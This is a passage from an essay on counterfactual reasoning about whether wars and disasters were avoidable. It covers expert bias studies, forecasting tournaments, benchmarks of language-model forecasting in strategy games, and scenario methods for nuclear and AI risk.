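A different president might have changed the situation before the decision arose, which is a difficulty for Harvey. Lebow gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which President John F. Kennedy responded to Soviet missiles in Cuba with a naval blockade. Richard Nixon, who narrowly lost to Kennedy in 1960, was more hawkish and might have ordered an air strike instead. But Nixon would probably also have sent American forces to support the failing Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. If those forces had overthrown Fidel Castro, there would have been no communist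 Cuba to receive the missiles. Similarly, Gore would have governed for two years before deciding about Iraq, and his earlier decisions could have made the war more or less likely.

Even if Harvey is right, the war may have been avoidable. Suppose the probability of an invasion was 0.95 under Bush and 0.60 under Gore. Gore would "probably" have invaded, yet his election would have lowered the probability by 0.35, which many analysts would call substantial. If the probability under Gore was instead 0.90, his election would have made hardly any difference. The word "probably" covers both cases, so a study of avoidability has to give a number or a range.

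In either case, the closeness of the election shows only that the antecedent could easily have been different, not how easily the war could have been avoided. Levy makes the general point that an accidental cause need not have an accidental result, because other forces may lead to the same result whichever way the accident goes.

### How to search for redirecting events

An analyst who looks only for the first replacement that comes to mind will tend to find one that suits a view already held. A more systematic search has five steps:

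1. List the standing conditions and estimate when each would have ended. For 1914, the expected completion of Russia's military programme gives a date of about 1917.
2. Look for other triggers. Count how often similar events had occurred, and note which features of the real trigger they lacked. The crises of 1905 to 1913 show both that Europe had frequent crises and that most crises did not cause a general war.
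3. Look for other actors who wanted the outcome or would have risked it. Lebow goes through the great powers one by one and finds that Britain was preoccupied with Ireland, that France felt weaker than Germany and that Russia wanted influence in the Balkans but not war. That leaves Germany and Austria-Hungary. The same question applies to a company that declines to build a dangerous AI system, since a competitor may build it instead.
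4. Ask how others would have responded to the change itself. For example, Lebow points out that if Germany had adopted Ludendorff's plan for a larger army, and France and Russia had each added half as many men, the German generals would have been back where they started.
5. Search equally hard for events that would have led further away from the outcome. The Austrian emperor died in 1916. If Franz Ferdinand had lived to succeed him, his plans to reduce Hungary's power might have caused a domestic conflict that left Vienna in no position to attack Serbia.

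The fifth step prevents a bias in the procedure. Someone who searches only for routes back to the original outcome will keep raising their estimate of its probability, and with enough imagination can make any event look inevitable.

The search also has to stop somewhere, because every imagined event has further consequences. Lebow advises researchers to focus on the most likely course of events that could undo the result they have in mind. They can then estimate its probability and include that estimate in P(O | do(a)).

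If several replacement triggers remain likely, the analyst should instead test an action aimed at the standing conditions. In 1914 this might have been an agreement that made Austria-Hungary more secure in the Balkans. Such an agreement would have blocked many routes to war at once, but it would have needed the consent of several governments, whereas cancelling the archduke's visit would have needed that of very few people.

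## How biased and how accurate what-if judgements are

Lebow and Schroeder disagreed about whether the First World War was avoidable. Such disagreements can come from honest differences over the evidence or from experts protecting theories they already hold. Psychologists have looked for signs of this bias by asking specialists which what-if claims they accept. Finding out whose claims are right is much harder, because nobody can rerun 1914. Researchers have been able to score counterfactual judgements only in simulations and games, which they can run again with one thing changed.

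### How experts reject a close call

A close-call counterfactual is a claim that an outcome nearly turned out differently. Experts who believe in a general theory have reason to dislike close calls that make its successes look lucky. For example, someone who credits nuclear deterrence with keeping the peace during the Cold War will not welcome the suggestion that the Cuban missile crisis nearly ended in nuclear war.

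Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, surveyed groups of 87 and 63 specialists about claims of this kind. A covering law is a generalisation meant to explain many cases, such as the rule that states band together against any state that threatens to dominate them. Experts can protect such a law from a close call in three ways. Suppose someone claims that Kennedy could easily have ordered an air strike on Cuba, and that nuclear war would have followed. An expert can:

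1. Reject the antecedent: Kennedy was too cautious to order a strike.
2. Reject the connecting principles: a strike would not have led to nuclear war, because both governments were terrified of one.
3. Offer a redirecting counterfactual: the two sides would have started fighting, but their leaders would have stopped in time.

The more strongly specialists believed in a theory, the more they tended to reject close calls that threatened it. Specialists with a high need for closure, a desire for definite answers that psychologists measure with a questionnaire, also tended to reject such close calls.

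A careful analyst will sometimes need each of these three replies. A well-supported theory is a good reason to doubt a close call, so the surveys cannot show that the specialists were wrong. Some may believe in deterrence because they studied many crises and found few that nearly ended in war. The link with need for closure is harder to defend, because a dislike of ambiguity is not evidence about Kennedy.

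In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses*, Tetlock (1998) had already reported stronger signs of bias in two studies of professional observers of world politics. In one, experts tended to reject close calls that undermined their preferred explanation of the past. In the other, experts whose forecasts had failed tended to accept close calls that made their forecasts seem nearly right. For instance, someone who had predicted that communists would still rule in Moscow in 1993 could say that the failed coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded. Tetlock called these two defences "I was not almost wrong" and "I was almost right". Both were more common among experts with a high need for closure and simplicity.

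An expert who thinks strong general forces govern history should be suspicious of both kinds of close call, and one who thinks accidents matter should be open to both. Being strict with one kind and lenient with the other is hard to justify. Some of the forecasts may have come close to being right, but that can't explain why the same kind of expert was so reluctant to admit close calls elsewhere.

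Analysts can check for this double standard by testing a welcome counterfactual against an objection they have used on an unwelcome one. For example, a historian may argue that saving Franz Ferdinand would only have delayed the war because the hostile alliances would have remained. That historian should then also doubt that a clearer British warning to Germany would have brought lasting peace, since the alliances would have survived that too.

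### The Cuban missile crisis experiments

Tetlock and Lebow also ran experiments on how the framing of a question affects the answer. They asked specialists to judge, for successive days of the Cuban missile crisis, how close to inevitable a peaceful ending had become and how possible the more violent endings still were. Since the crisis had to end one way or the other, the two probabilities for any given day should add up to 1.

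When the specialists judged the violent endings as a single group, their probabilities for peace and violence added up to only slightly more than 1. They also judged narrower cases, divided by, for example, whether the fighting spread beyond the Caribbean and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. The probabilities they gave these cases added up to much more than the probability they had given violence as a whole, which took the total for peace and violence well above 1. In effect, they judged that peace had become very likely and that war was still quite likely too.

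Psychologists call this pattern subadditivity, meaning that people give an event a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they give its parts. A broad label such as "a more violent ending" brings few specific scenarios to mind. Each narrower description prompts people to imagine how it could have happened, and they rarely lower their other estimates to compensate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a specialist puts the chance of peace on a certain day at 0.75 and the chance of violence at 0.28, for a total of 1.03. The specialist then estimates the chances of four kinds of violence separately, at 0.15, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08. These add up to 0.45, which raises the total to 1.20, although the specialist has learned nothing new about the crisis.

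Specialists with a low need for closure, who were the most willing to consider alternatives, were more susceptible to this effect and therefore more likely to contradict themselves. Those with a high need for closure were more consistent, but partly because they gave the alternatives little weight.

Tetlock and Lebow recommend using each way of thinking to correct the other. Imagining alternatives in detail counteracts hindsight bias, while theory and the rules of probability limit the total weight the alternatives can have. The analyst revises general beliefs and particular estimates in turn until they fit together, a process philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

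Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 makes each set of answers coherent, but the two sets can still disagree. In the invented example, dividing each probability by the total gives peace a probability of 0.73 before the specialist considers the four kinds of violence and 0.63 afterwards. Neither the experiment nor the arithmetic can show which is closer to the truth. The specialist could also divide the peaceful endings, for example into a Soviet retreat, a trade of missiles and a blockade that dragged on for months. If the analyst divides only the peaceful endings or only the violent ones, the way they are divided will influence the answer.

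The same error can bias a study of avoidability. A historian who lists eight ways leaders might have kept the peace in 1914 will tend to overestimate the chance of peace, and one who looks only for other routes to war will overestimate the chance of war.

### Scoring what-if judgements in simulations

A coherent what-if judgement can still be wrong, which matters to intelligence agencies because, after a failure, their analysts ask what would have prevented it and turn the answer into advice. In the late 2010s IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, set up a programme to study such judgements. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explains that few researchers had measured how accurate these judgements were, so there was little evidence that agencies were learning the right lessons.

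FOCUS tested forecasters on simulations because researchers can rerun a simulation as often as they like. The forecasters read about one run and predicted what would have happened if some condition had been different. The researchers ran the simulation many times with and without the change, so they knew how much difference it made on average. IARPA reports that hundreds of people took part.

The fullest account of the first round is Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions*. One simulation was Civilization V, a computer game in which players build empires, and the researchers had the computer play against itself. In one game, the Inca were by far the most powerful empire by turn 500. The forecasters had to judge whether the Inca would still have become the most powerful if the river around their capital had dried up at the start.

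Quartz followed two members of the team from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead. Both were "superforecasters", people who had scored in the top 2% in earlier tournaments on forecasting world events. Ezra Karger, then a PhD student in economics, began with base rates. The team had simulated 50 games with six civilisations each, and he calculated how often those 300 civilisations reached various population levels. Elaine Rich, a retired pharmacist, condensed the 57-page report on the game into about 200 words. They considered the river only after this, with help from online forums and teammates who knew the game. They even considered whether the drought might help the Inca by making them look weak early on, so that rivals attacked someone else.

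Four teams took part in the first round.

| Team | Members | Accuracy compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment | 30 superforecasters | 0.6 standard deviations higher |
| Raytheon BBN, a research firm | Volunteers from the public who had passed a screening test | 0.37 standard deviations higher |
| Charles River Analytics, a research firm | The firm's own team of forecasters | About the same |
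| Control group | Students training to be intelligence analysts | |

The superforecasters won three of the five Civilization rounds and every round of the other simulations. These results are good evidence that some teams judge counterfactuals better than others, but the scores only compare the teams with one another, so they do not measure how close even the best team came to the right answers.

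It is also unclear why the superforecasters won. They had a strong record, experience of working together and access to expert advisers, while the control group had no extra training in counterfactual forecasting. In a fairer test, half the students would have used the method and the other half would have worked as usual.

The hardest simulation was of a pandemic. The forecasters had data for a single county on an imaginary island and had to predict what would have happened across the island if schools had closed early. The superforecasters did best at this too. Rich and Karger said that talking to epidemiologists had helped a lot, but the epidemiologists' own predictions were "way off", according to the psychologist Barbara Mellers. Experts may therefore be more useful for advising forecasters than for making forecasts, but this conclusion is based on a few volunteers and one model of an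 epidemic.

### What the research teams published

When Quartz wrote about the first round, nobody had published research on the results. Two of the teams have since published work, but it focuses more on their procedures than on how accurate those procedures are.

The Raytheon BBN team developed a procedure called IMPACT. Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, in *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, describe a trial in which participants learned one of five simulations, practised the procedure for three hours and joined a team of three. Each team then spent 12 hours over six days answering 18 questions, six about each of three counterfactual scenarios. The procedure has three steps:

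1. Study the background, find out what happened in the original run and look for similar cases.
2. Draw up a causal model with at least five factors, state the direction and size of each one's influence, and make a first forecast.
3. Discuss disagreements with the team, consider any new evidence and make a final forecast.

Widmer and colleagues then compared ways of combining the members' answers. The table shows the change in error relative to a simple average of their final forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements.

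| What the combined forecast took into account | Change in error |
|---|---|
| Each member's earlier forecasts as well as the final one | −0.0066 |
| How closely members followed the procedure | −0.0052 |
| How much they took part in discussion | −0.0047 |
| Their use of words that suggest weighing opposing views | −0.0041 |
| Their scores on tests of numeracy and reflection | −0.0023 |
| Their confidence in themselves | −0.0009 |
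| Their performance in training | −0.0007 |
| Their own and their teammates' confidence in them | +0.0007 |
| Their accuracy about factual outcomes | +0.0019 |
| Their teammates' confidence in them | +0.0034 |

The best method counts each person's first forecast as well as their last, a technique known as the "crowd within". This is surprising, since people should know more by the last forecast. Widmer and colleagues point out that participants had done most of their analysis before the first forecast, so it was already informed. Group discussion may also have made some forecasts worse.

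All of these effects are small. With ten methods to choose from, some would probably have looked better than a simple average by luck alone. The practical advice, to write down a forecast before the discussion starts and keep it, is still easy to follow.

The results for confidence fit other research. Mellers and her colleagues asked people to estimate quantities such as the populations of countries, first alone and then after a group discussion. Nearly everyone thought the discussion had helped, but only about half became more accurate. Discussion improved estimates when the most confident members knew the most and worsened them when they knew the least. A panel of historians debating whether a war was avoidable could easily defer to whoever sounds surest, even when others know more.

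Charles River Analytics developed a framework called RAMPAGE to help analysts generate more and better hypotheses. *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis* (McDermott, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) describes its five stages, which run from gathering information through generating and comparing several possible paths to making a forecast. The researchers built a different version for each of five sets of challenges and present this as a sign of flexibility. But it also makes RAMPAGE harder to evaluate, because a good result might come from the framework or from its adaptation to one simulation. The firm's team did no better than the control group in the first round, which suggests that a structured procedure does not guarantee accuracy, though the team may have improved later.

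### Changing one condition in a strategy game

Karger later helped build *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), which tests how well artificial intelligence systems forecast events in Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. A language model reads a report on the first 60 turns of a game, with tables of each civilisation's cities, technologies and money and maps of its territory. It then answers questions about later turns, and continuing the game reveals the correct answers.

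Most of the questions are ordinary forecasts with no counterfactual. Lee and colleagues used 4,655 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240, and 2,310 questions about quantities. They scored the yes-or-no answers with the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

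Lee and colleagues look closely at nine models, whose average scores range from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (lower is better). The average across all nine is 0.205 at turn 90, 0.287 at turn 210 and 0.264 at turn 270. On the more distant questions, the models would have done better on average by always answering 50%. The models could read the reports almost perfectly, so their poor scores came from difficulty with prediction.

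For quantities, the models gave five points of a probability distribution, such as the value that the answer had, by the model's estimate, a 10% chance of falling below. Lee and colleagues scored these with the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far the whole distribution is from the true value. For a single-number forecast, the score is the distance between that number and the true value. They divided each score by a fixed range, such as 40 for the number of cities, so a forecast of 20 when the answer is 28 scores 8 ÷ 40, or 0.2.

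On this scale, the average error rises from 0.134 at turn 90 to 0.639 at turn 270. An error of 0.639 is equivalent to naming a single number and missing by 64% of the range. This increase supports the proximity rule's caution about distant consequents. However, these errors come from ordinary forecasts, and errors for counterfactuals could grow faster or more slowly.

The models also underestimated the risk of bad outcomes. By the last two horizons, about half of the civilisations' treasuries had fallen below the models' 10th-percentile forecasts, when only about 10% should have. This matters when such forecasts are used to judge whether a disaster could have been avoided, because they may understate how likely the disaster was.

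To test counterfactuals, Lee and colleagues copy the saved game at turn 60, change one thing and let the copy continue. The model has to estimate P(O | do(X)), the probability of outcome O if change X is made, and they score this estimate against the outcome of the altered game. They tried two changes, turning a civilisation's government into a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury.

They report an "intervention gain" for each model, which compares two forecasts by the same model, one made without information about the change and one made with it. Both are scored against what happens in the altered game, and a positive gain means that the information brought the forecast closer to that result. The gain is easy to misread as a measure of how well the model predicts the effect of the change. All nine models had positive average gains, of 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062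 for the gold.

A model can get a positive gain even if it is wrong about a change's effect. Suppose it gives a civilisation called Komi a 0.60 chance of having more than 25 cities at turn 240, and raises this to 0.70 given that Komi will become a republic. In the altered game, Komi passes 25 cities. The squared error drops from 0.16 to 0.09, for a gain of 0.07. But if Komi would also have passed 25 cities without the change, becoming a republic made no difference to the answer, and the model gained by overestimating its effect.

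To measure the effect itself, researchers have to compare many runs of the altered and unaltered games, as FOCUS did, because luck may decide a single run. As a step in that direction, Lee and colleagues suggest running each world many times with different random numbers and scoring forecasts against how often the event occurs.

A check on another model, Claude Opus 4.5, was less encouraging. Its Brier score was 0.169 for ordinary forecasts, 0.165 when the question contained a conditional clause that changed nothing, and 0.360 with the real change to a republic. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to the change itself, not just to the word "if". But with the real change, it did much worse than someone who always answers 50%. The altered games may have been harder to predict, and the model's ordinary forecasts might have done even worse in them, so a model can gain from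 learning about a change and still forecast badly.

Lee and colleagues also tried a version of the ordinary questions, 24 in all, on ten members of the public. The participants' average error was 0.171, and combining their answers reduced it to 0.154. Spreading the probability evenly over all the possible answers would have given an error of 0.152. Such a small test on the public is weak evidence of how well trained forecasters could do.

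The nine models all date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Generally more capable models did better on the yes-or-no questions, with a correlation of about 0.48 across 31 models, so newer ones would probably score better on ordinary forecasts. The two pilot changes are too few to show whether newer models would also be better at predicting the effects of a change.

### Language models on open questions about history

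Historians rarely ask what-if questions that have a numerical answer. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, tested six language models on 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. The questions came from public sources, including Quora and a forum for alternate history; 113 concerned science and technology, 79 concerned history and society, and 28 were mixed.

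Nobody knows the right answers to what-if questions, so Wang and colleagues scored the reasoning. Another language model broke each answer into claims and the causal links between them, then checked whether the answer supported each link. It also marked the answer against a list of requirements for that question, such as keeping to the premise, covering the main mechanisms and admitting uncertainty. The final score was the average of the two marks. The automatic scores had a correlation of 0.83 with human judges' scores, compared with 0.94 between the judges.

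GPT-5.5 did best, with 64.62 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11. The other four models scored between 52 and 57. The models generally did worse on history and society than on science. GPT-5.5's answers supported about 73% of the causal links on scientific questions but only 57% on historical and social ones. This makes sense because physical laws limit what can follow from a change, whereas people can respond to it in many ways.

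Among answers that scored below 60, the most common fault was a causal gap, in which a model named a plausible consequence without explaining how it would come about. Depending on the model, 49% to 70% of these weak answers had a causal gap, and 15% to 39% showed "premise drift", in which the model departed from the altered world it was supposed to describe. Human historians can make the same mistakes. Premise drift is often a failure of cotenability, because a later step relies on something the antecedent has removed. A causal gap leaves out a step whose probability the analyst should have estimated.

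These scores measure how well a model explains its answer, not whether the answer is true. A model could earn high marks for describing a plausible chain of events from Franz Ferdinand's survival to peace in 1918, even if Germany would in fact have gone to war in 1916. ForecastBench-Sim has the opposite limitation, because it rewards a correct forecast whatever the reasoning behind it. Ideally, a test of counterfactual skill would score both the reasoning and the answer. Researchers could do this in a simulation by asking forecasters to explain their answers and checking each step of the explanation against the altered run.

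### How far game results carry over to politics

Judging probabilities seems to be partly a general skill. The superforecasters, who were known for predicting real events, also did best at judging counterfactuals in games most of them had never played. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between 30 models' scores on Freeciv and their scores on a benchmark of real-world questions.

But the correlation depends heavily on how far ahead the questions look. It is 0.63 for Freeciv questions about turn 90 and 0.17 for those about turn 210. It also compares ordinary forecasts only with each other. Nobody can calculate the matching figure for counterfactuals, because real-world counterfactuals have no known answers. The psychologist Don Moore, who worked on the Good Judgment Project but not on FOCUS, doubts that the superforecasters' skill extends to every field. His research suggests that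 people who overcome overconfidence in one area may still be overconfident in another.

Games are also simpler than politics. The rules of Freeciv are fixed, and its computer-controlled civilisations follow a program. Lee and colleagues warn that skill at predicting these civilisations may not transfer to opponents who adapt as people do. In July 1914, each government tried to guess what the others would do and to influence their guesses.

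The two tests also resemble different tasks. Like historians, forecasters in FOCUS read about a whole game before judging how it might have gone, so hindsight could mislead them. The models in ForecastBench-Sim saw only the first 60 turns, so they were closer to the position of someone deciding what to do next. A person or model that is good at one task may be worse at the other.

Perhaps the biggest difference is the supply of similar cases. Karger could start from 300 simulated civilisations before he considered the Inca. Robyn Dawes demanded this kind of evidence for every counterfactual, but historians almost never have it. For the outbreak of the First World War, they have about four earlier crises to compare, and in each one the governments were still reacting to the crisis before.

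## Using the rules before the outcome is known

In May 2003, the American occupation authority in Iraq disbanded the Iraqi army. Analysts have since asked whether the insurgency of 2005 would have been much smaller if the authority had kept the army together. An official could have asked the same question in April 2003, when the answer might still have changed the decision.

"Counterfactuals, Past and Future", the political scientist Steven Weber's chapter in Tetlock and Belkin's 1996 collection, argues that counterfactuals about the past and the future have much in common. Johnson (2022), in *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age*, explains Weber's idea with a timeline. The analyst inserts an antecedent at some moment, whether in 1914 or next year, and everything after it is an imagined future. Most of the rules for historical counterfactuals therefore still apply to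 future ones, though some change.

| Rule | When the outcome is known | When it lies ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal rewrite | Alter as few established facts as possible | Find the smallest action that an actor could really take |
| Process tracing | Use minutes, diaries and memoirs | Use current statements, budgets, votes and other indicators |
| Cotenability | The antecedent and connecting principles can all be true together | The same |
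| Projectability | Check the connecting principles against other past cases | Also check them against events as they happen |
| Proximity | Trust distant consequents less | The same |
| Redirecting counterfactuals | Look for other routes to the outcome | The same |

### The smallest action and the other routes

Historians prefer small changes because they want to isolate one cause, so an accident such as the duke of Alba's illness makes a good antecedent. Someone who wants to prevent a disaster can't decide that an accident will happen, so they have to consider actions instead. A small action is still preferable, though now because it usually needs fewer people's consent. If only a large action would work, the analyst should say so.

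Elman and colleagues report the historian Francis Gavin's warning that counterfactuals can draw researchers towards individuals and accidents, which are easier to imagine changing than complex structures. An adviser looking for the smallest action could likewise recommend replacing a reckless minister when the main danger is an arms race.

Cotenability applies in the same way before the outcome is known. If a plan assumes that a government will sign a treaty because it fears a weapon, a later step can't assume that the government has stopped fearing it. The analyst also searches for other routes to the outcome in the same way, but has one more possibility to consider.

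In his work on the Iraq War, Frank Harvey compares three histories: Bush is president and there is war, Gore is president and there is peace, and Gore is president and there is war anyway. He thinks scholars neglect the third and so give policymakers the wrong lessons. Before the outcome is known, there is also a future in which nobody acts and the disaster doesn't happen.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster has a probability of 0.10 if nobody acts and 0.06 if a government does. In 100 such situations, action would prevent four disasters, and 90 situations would have ended safely without it. Action would therefore make the difference in only 4 of the 94 safe cases, though a government that acts and sees no disaster will be tempted to take the credit. The action may still be worth taking if the disaster is terrible enough.

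### Losing hindsight

Nobody can suffer from hindsight bias about an event that has not happened. Johnson points out that people in 1913 would have judged the chance of averting a great war very differently from people in 2022.

But historians also lose useful information when they give up hindsight. Someone who studies 1914 can examine each step of at least one path that led to war, while someone who studies a future war has to choose which of many possible wars to examine without knowing whether any path leads there.

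People can come to see their own predictions as inevitable, just as they do past events. The philosopher Noel Hendrickson calls this "foresight bias" in a guide for intelligence analysts, the U.S. Army War College's *Counterfactual Reasoning* (2008). Johnson describes a similar problem in organisations, where officials plan around an "official future", shared assumptions that they rarely question. An analyst who accepts the official future may overlook a disaster, while one who has spent months on a disaster scenario may come to think the disaster is unavoidable.

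### Tracing a process that is still under way

The biggest disadvantage of using the rules before the outcome is known is that the archives are not yet available. Anyone studying a current decision is in a similar position to people in Britain in late May 1940, who could hear what Churchill said in public but could not read Halifax's draft approach to Mussolini.

As in historical cases, public statements are usually weak evidence. Budgets and votes tend to be stronger, because they use up money or political support. Suppose an analyst gives a 0.30 probability that a government is seriously considering an arms treaty. The probability of a friendly speech is 0.70 if the government is serious and 0.60 if it isn't, so hearing one raises the estimate only to 0.33. The probability that the budget includes money for a team of inspectors is 0.50 if the government is serious and 0.05 if it isn't,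 so finding that money would raise the estimate from 0.30 to 0.81.

Working before the outcome is known also has advantages. The people involved are alive, and some will answer questions. Analysts can also write down what they expect to see next and check whether it happens. For example, they might predict that if the government is serious about the treaty, it will appoint a negotiator before the talks open. Historians can make similar predictions only about documents that nobody has read yet.

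Andrew Bennett discussed this use of the method in a 2015 article, *Using Process Tracing to Improve Policy Making*, with the 2003 intervention in Iraq as his negative case. The search for Iraqi weapons shows how such reasoning can fail. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles of banned weapons by the time the invasion began in March 2003. Finding none should have lowered officials' confidence that the stockpiles existed, by an amount that depends on how likely the inspectors were to miss them.

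Suppose an official was 90% sure that Iraq had stockpiles, and 98% sure that inspectors would find nothing if it had none. If the inspectors had a 40% chance of missing real stockpiles, their empty search should have lowered the official's confidence to 79%. But if the official assumed that Iraq hid its weapons so well that inspectors would miss them 95% of the time, confidence should have stayed at about 90%. On that assumption, the inspections could hardly have changed anyone's mind, however long they lasted. An official who had written down the chance of an empty search before the inspectors arrived would have found it harder to explain the result away.

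### Reasoning forward through scenarios

International relations scholars have mostly looked for general laws, such as the claim that democracies rarely fight one another. In "God Gave Physics the Easy Problems" (2000), Steven Bernstein, Richard Ned Lebow, Janice Gross Stein and Steven Weber argued that the field should supplement these with scenarios about specific situations. A general law may indicate that wars become more likely when power shifts, but an official who wants to prevent a war needs to know who might start it, over what and when.

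Scholars in the field have been slow to follow this advice. Researchers who checked its journals some two decades later found that a growing number of articles offered predictions, but only a small and stable share made predictions about concrete situations. Even fewer developed a narrative or specified a period. Nobody can identify a decision point from an undated prediction, because it doesn't show how long the actor has to act.

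Johnson, drawing on Weber and the scenario planner Peter Schwartz, suggests starting with what is already fairly certain. Schwartz lists slow changes such as population growth, constrained situations such as budgets and electoral cycles, developments already "in the pipeline", and unavoidable collisions. The analyst then builds the scenarios around what is both uncertain and important. The fairly certain elements also help to date decision points, since an election or a budget deadline may set the last day a government can act.

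One objection is that the past limits what a historian can imagine, but the number of possible futures is infinite. Johnson replies that analysts can use tested generalisations, stay within current science and rely mostly on conditions that already exist or soon will. These limits make the task manageable, but they could also exclude the surprises that scenarios are supposed to reveal.

### Hendrickson's step-by-step guide

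Hendrickson's guide contains twenty principles in three stages. He thinks analysts usually rush to the last stage, the consequences, and go wrong because they skipped the first two.

The analyst begins by working out how the antecedent would come about. "Iran develops nuclear weapons" could mean that it does so alone, buys materials on the black market or steals them from another nuclear power. An Iran that defied heavy sanctions to get the bomb might behave differently from one that never faced any. Hendrickson ranks these back-stories on three criteria:

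- Length: the less time between the first departure from the expected course and the antecedent, the better.
- Trigger: the more probable the first event, the better.
- Unity: the fewer separate chains of events that have to converge, the better.

Of two back-stories, the one that does better on more criteria is more plausible. Hendrickson expects the analyst to find the best back-story by comparing them in pairs, but this can fail, as an invented example shows.

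| Back-story | Length | Probability of the trigger | Separate chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 1 year | 0.1 | 2 |
| Black market | 2 years | 0.3 | 3 |
| Iran's own work | 3 years | 0.2 | 1 |

The theft back-story beats the black-market one on length and unity, and the black-market one beats Iran's own work on length and trigger. But Iran's own work beats theft on trigger and unity, so the comparisons form a cycle and no back-story is best overall. Counting criteria also ignores the size of the differences, which Hendrickson uses only to break ties. An analyst who finds such a cycle can check whether the conclusion holds for each of the three back-stories.

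Next, the analyst asks, in chronological order, whether each event already expected between the antecedent and the date of interest would still happen. A forecast of trade between the United States and Canada might survive a nuclear-armed Iran, but a forecast of American relations with Iraq probably would not. Hendrickson keeps an event if the antecedent leaves its probability unchanged or raises it. He also keeps it if its probability falls but stays high enough, which he takes to mean at least above 0.5.

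Judging the events in an old forecast one by one, and keeping only those that still seem likely, is a practical way to check cotenability, because analysts often add a new event to a forecast without revising the rest. But each event the analyst keeps becomes part of the background for judging the next. If each of five events has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, all five would pass, but the probability that all five happen is only about 0.33. Analysts should therefore carry the probabilities forward instead of treating every event that passes as settled.

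In the last stage, Hendrickson redefines "would" and "might". A consequence "would" occur if it has a probability above zero that the analyst can estimate well, and "might" occur if it has one that the analyst can't. Many philosophers use a stricter standard, under which something would happen only if it happens in every case consistent with the antecedent, but almost nothing interesting in politics could meet it. Hendrickson's distinction between measurable and unmeasurable risks is useful, but the wording is misleading. It's safer to report the probability itself, because an analyst using these definitions could write that Iran "would" arm the militant group Hezbollah when the estimated chance was 5%.

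The U.S. Army War College guide also warns against some tempting inferences, such as chaining two conditional claims. Suppose Hezbollah could get nuclear weapons if Iran developed them, and Israel would suffer a nuclear attack if Hezbollah could get them. It does not follow that Israel would suffer a nuclear attack if Iran developed them. The most plausible way for Hezbollah to get the weapons may not involve Iran, and a weapon that Iran supplied might come with Iranian control over its use. An analyst who links two separately plausible claims therefore has to check that the second still holds in the situation the first describes.

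Adding a condition to an antecedent can also change the answer. Hendrickson suggests that a nuclear-armed Syria might attack Israel, but might not if Saudi Arabia had nuclear weapons too. Similarly, preventive action may fail once a rival responds.

Hendrickson proposes that analysts make only conditional claims about the future, of the form "if X happened, Y would or might follow". He argues that this makes their assumptions explicit and lets them reason from events that haven't happened yet. Conditional claims suit the study of avoidability, which compares the outcome if someone acts with the outcome if nobody does. But a government that can prepare for only a few dangers also needs to know how likely each X is.

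### Two attempts to apply this to AI

Johnson applies Tetlock and Belkin's rules to the risk that new technologies, including AI, could help turn a crisis into a nuclear war. He sketches three scenarios involving the United States and China:

1. China rehearses a limited nuclear strike on Taiwan. To find out whether it is only an exercise, the United States activates AI-assisted malware hidden in China's military command networks. China discovers the malware and takes it for the start of an attack, and both sides prepare for war.
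2. An unknown group attacks both countries' early-warning satellites, and each country blames the other. American malware aimed at China's conventional forces accidentally disables part of its nuclear command system. China hands some launch authority to AI decision-support systems, then fires nuclear weapons at American bases on Guam.
3. Russian proxies spread fake evidence that Chinese missiles are moving. The United States plants malware in Chinese missile systems and lets China know. China can't tell how many of its missiles still work, and strikes first for fear of losing them.

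Johnson gives no probabilities, because he considers such estimates very crude in world politics. He wants the scenarios to unsettle officials who are too confident that they can control a crisis. He also notes that people find an event more plausible after reading a vivid, narrow account of it, and he sees this as a way to widen their idea of what is possible. Tetlock and Lebow's experiments on the Cuban missile crisis show the danger of this approach, since detailed descriptions raised experts' probability estimates without adding any new information. If the second scenario has five uncertain steps, each with a one-in-two chance, its probability is about 3%, even after the first shots of a conflict.

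Johnson says the scenarios support his hypothesis that nuclear rivals are more likely to escalate if they have these technologies. He reasons that without them, the first chain of events could not happen and the other two would be less likely. This is circular, because he wrote the technologies into each chain. Without malware or AI, a crisis over Taiwan could still lead to nuclear war by another route. To support the hypothesis, he would have to compare the total risk of war with and without the technologies.

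The scenarios are more useful for finding decision points. In all three, the United States uses malware against Chinese military systems during a crisis. A peacetime decision to keep malware out of any network that helps control nuclear weapons would interrupt the first scenario and might interrupt the others. This would be a fairly small action because one government could take it alone, although its rival would have trouble verifying it. Johnson does not draw this conclusion, but he observes that systems serving both nuclear and conventional forces are a recurring source of danger.

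Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, imagine that physicists had made the atomic bomb possible in the early 1930s, during the Great Depression and the rise of Hitler. Germany or Japan might have used it in a war of conquest, or fear of it might have prevented the Second World War. They don't claim to know which would have happened. They conclude that a technology's effects depend on the state of the world when it arrives, and propose a "dual approach" to AI. In this approach, analysts write one set of scenarios about how AI develops and another about the world around it, then combine each AI scenario with several of the world scenarios.

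As a test of causation, the thought experiment breaks the minimal-rewrite rule. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and moving that discovery most of a decade earlier would mean rewriting much of the history of physics. Virmajoki and Laakkonen's own account contains a smaller change. In the mid-1930s the physicist Leo Szilard offered the British government his patent on the nuclear chain reaction to keep the idea secret, but the War Office turned him down. Only that decision would have to change, though the effect might have been slight because nobody yet knew that uranium could sustain such a reaction.

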